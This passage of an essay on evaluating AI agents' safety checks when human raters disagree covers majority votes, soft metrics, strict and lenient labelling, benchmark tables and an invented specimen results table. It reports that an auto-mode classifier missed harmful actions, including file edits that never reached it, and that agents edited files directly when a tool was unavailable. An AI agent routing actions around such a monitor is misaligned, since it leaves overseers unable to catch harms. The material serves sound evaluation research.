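When experts split three to two, *p* is 0.6, and an expert who judges 100 such cases has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching the majority on 80 or more. If nine in ten experts agree on every case, the chance is 99%. An expert may therefore score low because the cases are contested, not because of poor judgment.

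In this model, experts are also hard to tell from novices when *p* is low. A random guesser scores 50%, so an expert leads by only 10 points when *p* is 0.6, compared with 40 when *p* is 0.9.

Differences between experts and AI models shrink for a related reason. Suppose each split case has a right answer, and the majority finds it 60% of the time. A system that is right with probability *a* will match the majority with probability 0.6*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*), or 0.4 + 0.2*a*. Any real difference in accuracy therefore shrinks to a fifth of its size. For medical devices, this would turn the 26-point gap on unanimous cases into about 5 points, which is what the radiologist study found on the split ones. With only 50 X-rays, such a close match is partly luck. The calculation also assumes that the true gap is as large on hard X-rays as on easy ones.

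The paper's stronger claim is that any classifier, human or machine, should score about 60% on cases decided by three-to-two votes. That is too strong, because it holds only if experts in general would split in the same proportion. If the two dissenters made mistakes, most other experts will agree with the majority label, and a good model's output will match it too.

### Telling debatable cases from slips

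In the running example, three raters split on 155 of the 1,000 cases only because of rating errors. An evaluator who reported that "15.5% of cases are contested" would imply that reasonable people disagree about them, when careful rereading would settle every one.

Asking a fourth rater to judge the split cases helps distinguish slips from real disagreement. If all the splits are slips, the fourth rater would side with the majority on 89% of them, given the running example's error rates. Under the coin-toss model, the figure would be 67% for two-to-one votes. With 155 cases, chance alone would rarely hide a difference that large. A result between the two would suggest a mixture of slips and real disagreement.

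The radiologist study in effect made this check. The other three radiologists agreed with three-to-two majorities 63% of the time, close to the 60% that the coin-toss model predicts. Raters with the running example's error rates would have agreed 88% of the time if slips alone had caused the splits. Most of the split X-rays were therefore probably hard for any radiologist. They could still have had a right answer, and a later scan or operation might have revealed it for some of them.

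The remedy for disagreement between raters depends on its cause. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish disagreement that arises because raters misunderstand the task or make mistakes, because the instructions are ambiguous, or because raters hold different values. Better training and checks reduce the first kind, and clearer wording reduces the second. Differences in values require a decision about whose views should count. For example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a rater should flag a text that quotes such language to teach people about it. Clarifying the rule would settle the label, but whoever clarifies it has to make a value judgement.

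Asking raters to explain why they disagree takes time, and people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a simple model to each rater's past labels. It predicts "unsafe" from the presence of concepts such as weapons or drugs, chosen from a list of 483. The models predicted the labels of AI raters with more than 80% accuracy. Comparing two raters' models can reveal that one rater reacts to any mention of a weapon and the other doesn't. A list of topics would reveal less about disagreements over agents' actions, which are often about what the user had authorised.

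A more experienced reviewer could recheck the split cases with fuller evidence and remove those in which someone misread a command or missed a fact. The reviewer shouldn't decide which label is right in the remaining cases because, as Elangovan and colleagues point out, an adjudicator's verdict is one more expert opinion, and a different adjudicator might have chosen the other label.

### Harms hidden among the contested cases

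In the running example, unanimous cases give a missed-harm rate of 5.1% and a false-alarm rate of 2.0%, close to the true 5% and 2%. Dropping the split cases works here only because the agent does equally well on every case. The split cases include 27 of the 100 harms. If all five of the agent's misses were among those 27, its true missed-harm rate over the whole set would still be 5%, but the rate on unanimous cases would be about 0.2%. Reporting only the unanimous cases would then make the agent look almost perfect, even though it missed nearly one in five of the harms that divided the raters.

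Agents probably tend to do worse on contested cases. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode's miss rate was nearly three times as high for dangerous commands that testers approved as for those they caught.

Scoring the split cases by majority vote also doesn't reliably show whether the agent is weak. If errors are independent, the agent in the running example would appear to miss 24% of the harms in this group, although its true rate there is 5%. Most of the apparent misses are harmless cases that two raters wrongly flagged. A high missed-harm rate on contested cases could therefore come from a weak agent, wrong labels or a real difference of opinion, and the evaluator needs a second reading to know which.

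### Soft metrics

Some researchers keep all the cases in one score but count divided cases partly on each side. If two of three raters flag a case and the agent carries on, the evaluator counts two thirds of a missed harm and one third of a correct decision. These measures are called soft metrics, and researchers in information retrieval used them more than 20 years ago. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) took a related approach. According to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025), this approach accounted for raters who contradict their own earlier answers, then averaged a system's score over the raters.

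Lionetti and colleagues define soft versions of two standard measures, including the AUC, for systems that give each case a risk score. They sort the cases from highest to lowest score, then go down the list, adding each case's share of positive votes to a running count of true positives and the remaining share to a count of false positives.

They then compared four image-recognition models on nine medical tasks, and the soft measures often changed which model came first. On one chest X-ray task, the ordinary and soft AUC had an R² of only 0.465, where 1 would mean that one perfectly predicted the other. That figure rests on four models, so a change in one could alter it considerably. A more persuasive finding is that soft measures gave more consistent rankings than ordinary ones when the raters' labels were resampled across 13 tasks.

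A steadier ranking can still be based on biased rates. In the running example, however many raters the evaluator used, a soft missed-harm rate based on vote shares would be 36%, the same as with one rater per case. Every wrong flag still counts toward that rate, whereas a majority vote among three raters would overrule most wrong flags and give 10.9%. Soft metrics therefore suit cases where the votes reflect a real range of opinion, but they are a poor choice when raters mostly make careless mistakes. Elangovan and colleagues also doubt that soft labels can distinguish experts from novices on evenly divided cases.

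### What to report about contested cases

The most informative figure for contested cases is how often the agent intervened at each level of rater support. If an agent intervenes in 60% of cases where three of five raters favoured intervention and 30% of cases where two did, it at least intervenes more often when more experts favour it. Matching the vote shares exactly isn't a sensible target, because an agent could do that by intervening at random with those probabilities.

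Recording the kind of intervention also helps. Asking the user to confirm is often a good response when the record doesn't show what the user allowed, and it is much less disruptive than a refusal. AURA-Eval records clarification, confirmation, alternatives and refusal separately.

An evaluator can then rescore the whole test set under a strict and a lenient reading. In the simplest version, every contested case warrants intervention under the strict reading and none does under the lenient one. Compared with the rates for clear-cut cases alone, strict scoring changes only the missed-harm rate, and lenient scoring changes only the false-alarm rate.

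ASSEBench tests models that judge whether agents behaved safely. Its builders marked ambiguous records and then relabelled them under a strict and a lenient standard (Luo, Dai and colleagues, *AgentAuditor*, 2025). The strict and lenient versions contain the same 1,476 records. The table gives the accuracy of six models that were current when the test came out.

| Model | Strict labels | Lenient labels |
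|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 90.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 77.8% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.6% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.0% | 82.6% |

Claude ranks first of the six under the strict standard and last under the lenient one. An evaluator who published results under only one standard would be making a policy choice that decided the ranking. If Gemini gave the same verdicts both times, its 14.6-point swing means the two standards label at least about 15% of the records differently.

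Models can adapt when they know which standard applies. Luo and colleagues gave each model worked examples with labels from the relevant version, and Gemini then scored 91% on both versions. Developers could likewise state the intended standard in an agent's instructions. A low score would then reflect a failure to apply that standard rather than a wrong guess about which one the evaluator intended.

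The choice between readings should depend on how bad each error is. Suppose a missed harm is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and the share of raters who favour intervention stands for the probability that it is warranted. Intervening then has the lower expected loss whenever that share is above 1 / (1 + *k*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is a half, which is majority rule. If a wiped database is nine times as bad as an unnecessary interruption, the threshold is 10%, and the agent should stop even if only one rater in five would have stopped it.

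### Whether a majority should decide

There are good reasons to let a majority vote settle contested cases. An agent has to do something in each case, and a company can reasonably appoint a panel to decide what its policy requires. Treating the vote as binding also stops evaluators from leaving awkward cases out of the score. If most disagreements come from careless labeling errors, the majority is usually right.

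But a narrow vote is weak evidence of how another panel would vote. If 60% of qualified raters favour intervention, a panel of five will vote against it about a third of the time. The agent's score on that case then depends on which five people the evaluator hired. Oesterling and colleagues add that majority voting doesn't clarify unclear rules and can silence minority views. Majority voting also ignores how harmful each error would be.

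Treating a panel's majority vote as the correct label makes most sense when the panel has the authority to interpret the policy and will keep interpreting it after the agent's release. The resulting rate measures compliance with the panel's interpretation, and the evaluator should describe it that way. A few hired raters don't have that authority, so the evaluator should report a three-to-two vote among them as divided.

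AURA-Eval relies on majority labels. In the human audit described earlier, about a third of the items had divided labels. Shang and colleagues had people check three kinds of label, and some kinds drew more disagreement than others. On whether an action was safe, pairs of raters agreed 88.9% of the time on average. With three raters and two possible answers, this means that 70 items were unanimous and 14 were split, so about 17% were contested under a unanimity rule. That is close to the 15.5% that error alone produces in the running example, so it doesn't prove that any of the 14 were truly debatable.

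Agreement between model judges and people followed the same pattern as the radiologists'. A panel of five models matched the human safety label on 66 of the 84 items, or 78.6%. When all five models agreed, they matched the human label 97.4% of the time, which implies a rate of about 62% or 63% when they disagreed. The audit deliberately included items that divided the judges, so agreement across the whole benchmark is probably higher than 78.6%.

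Shang and colleagues exclude responses without a majority verdict from their main results. In the audit, 16 of the 17 items without a clear winner concerned how far the agent had recognised the risk. The exclusion hardly affected safety verdicts, because five judges choosing between two options always produce a majority. Narrow votes on safety therefore stay in the published rates and count as much as unanimous ones.

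The benchmark also reduces disagreement by giving the judges a written account of each scenario's risk and asking only whether the action avoided it, but this settles some debatable questions in advance. In one set of variations, the builders removed a chance for someone to review the action before it took effect, and 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. One of these variations is the earlier case of the customers' contact details. A rater who thinks the user had the right to decide in that case would count fewer of the 45 as failures.

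### Ambiguous requests in the auto mode stress test

An ambiguous request can still have a clear-cut label. The April 2026 stress test by Ji and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous requests, but a fixed list of authorised targets determined the correct label for each action. Auto mode had a missed-harm rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and a false-alarm rate of 19.8% in this test, compared with 17% and 0.4% in Anthropic's own tests a month earlier.

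Ambiguity explains only part of this. Auto mode doesn't send edits inside the project folder to its classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions were such edits. Readers can use the published rates to calculate how many errors came from each route.

| | Missed harms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked the action | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Action never reached the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
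| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Auto mode missed 51 of the 115 missed harms, or 44%, because the classifier never saw the action. Those unchecked actions also made the false-alarm rate look better, since auto mode can't wrongly block an action it doesn't check. The problem was worst in clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of harms. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files directly. Sending those edits to the classifier might have prevented some of the 51 misses, but better judgement about ambiguous requests wouldn't have prevented any.

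The remaining 70.3% is still far above 17%, but the two tests differed in their tasks as well as in their ambiguity. To isolate the effect of ambiguity, an evaluator would have to run each task twice, once with the permission spelled out and once without, as Qu and colleagues did in their study of overeager coding agents.

Contested labels can't explain much of the result either. In the earlier check of 50 actions, three had no clear correct answer. At that rate, about 15 of the 253 would be contested. Even if all 15 had counted as missed harms, removing them would lower the overall rate only from 81.0% to 78.7%.

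### A specimen results table

The figures below describe an invented evaluation, separate from the running example. Five raters judged each of 1,000 cases without seeing the agent's decisions. The evaluator decided in advance that three-to-two votes either way would count as contested. The intervals account only for sampling variation in the cases.

| Illustrative results | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
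|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear-cut cases** | 920 of 1,000 | 92% | |
| Missed harm | 5 of 90 | 5.6% | 2% to 12% |
| False alarms | 16 of 830 | 1.9% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| **Contested cases** | 80 of 1,000 | 8% | |
| Agent intervened where three of five raters favoured it | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| Agent intervened where two of five raters favoured it | 15 of 50 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| A sixth rater sided with the majority | 56 of 80 | 70% | 59% to 79% |
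| **All cases, strict reading** | | | |
| Missed harm | 52 of 170 | 30.6% | 24% to 38% |
| False alarms | 16 of 830 | 1.9% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| **All cases, lenient reading** | | | |
| Missed harm | 5 of 90 | 5.6% | 2% to 12% |
| False alarms | 49 of 910 | 5.4% | 4.1% to 7.0% |

The sixth rater's verdicts suggest that most of the contested cases are debatable, since slips alone would have put agreement nearer 90%. The agent's missed-harm rate is 5.6% or 30.6% depending on the reading, and a simple majority vote would have given 14.2% without showing that range. The worst case is 38%, higher than the strict figure, and it applies if intervention was warranted in exactly those contested cases where the agent carried on.

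For a developer who considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a false alarm, this agent most needs to change how it handles the contested cases. If the raters' votes are treated as probabilities, the expected errors from its decisions on those 80 cases are as bad as 207 false alarms. Intervening in all 80 would be as bad as 42 false alarms.
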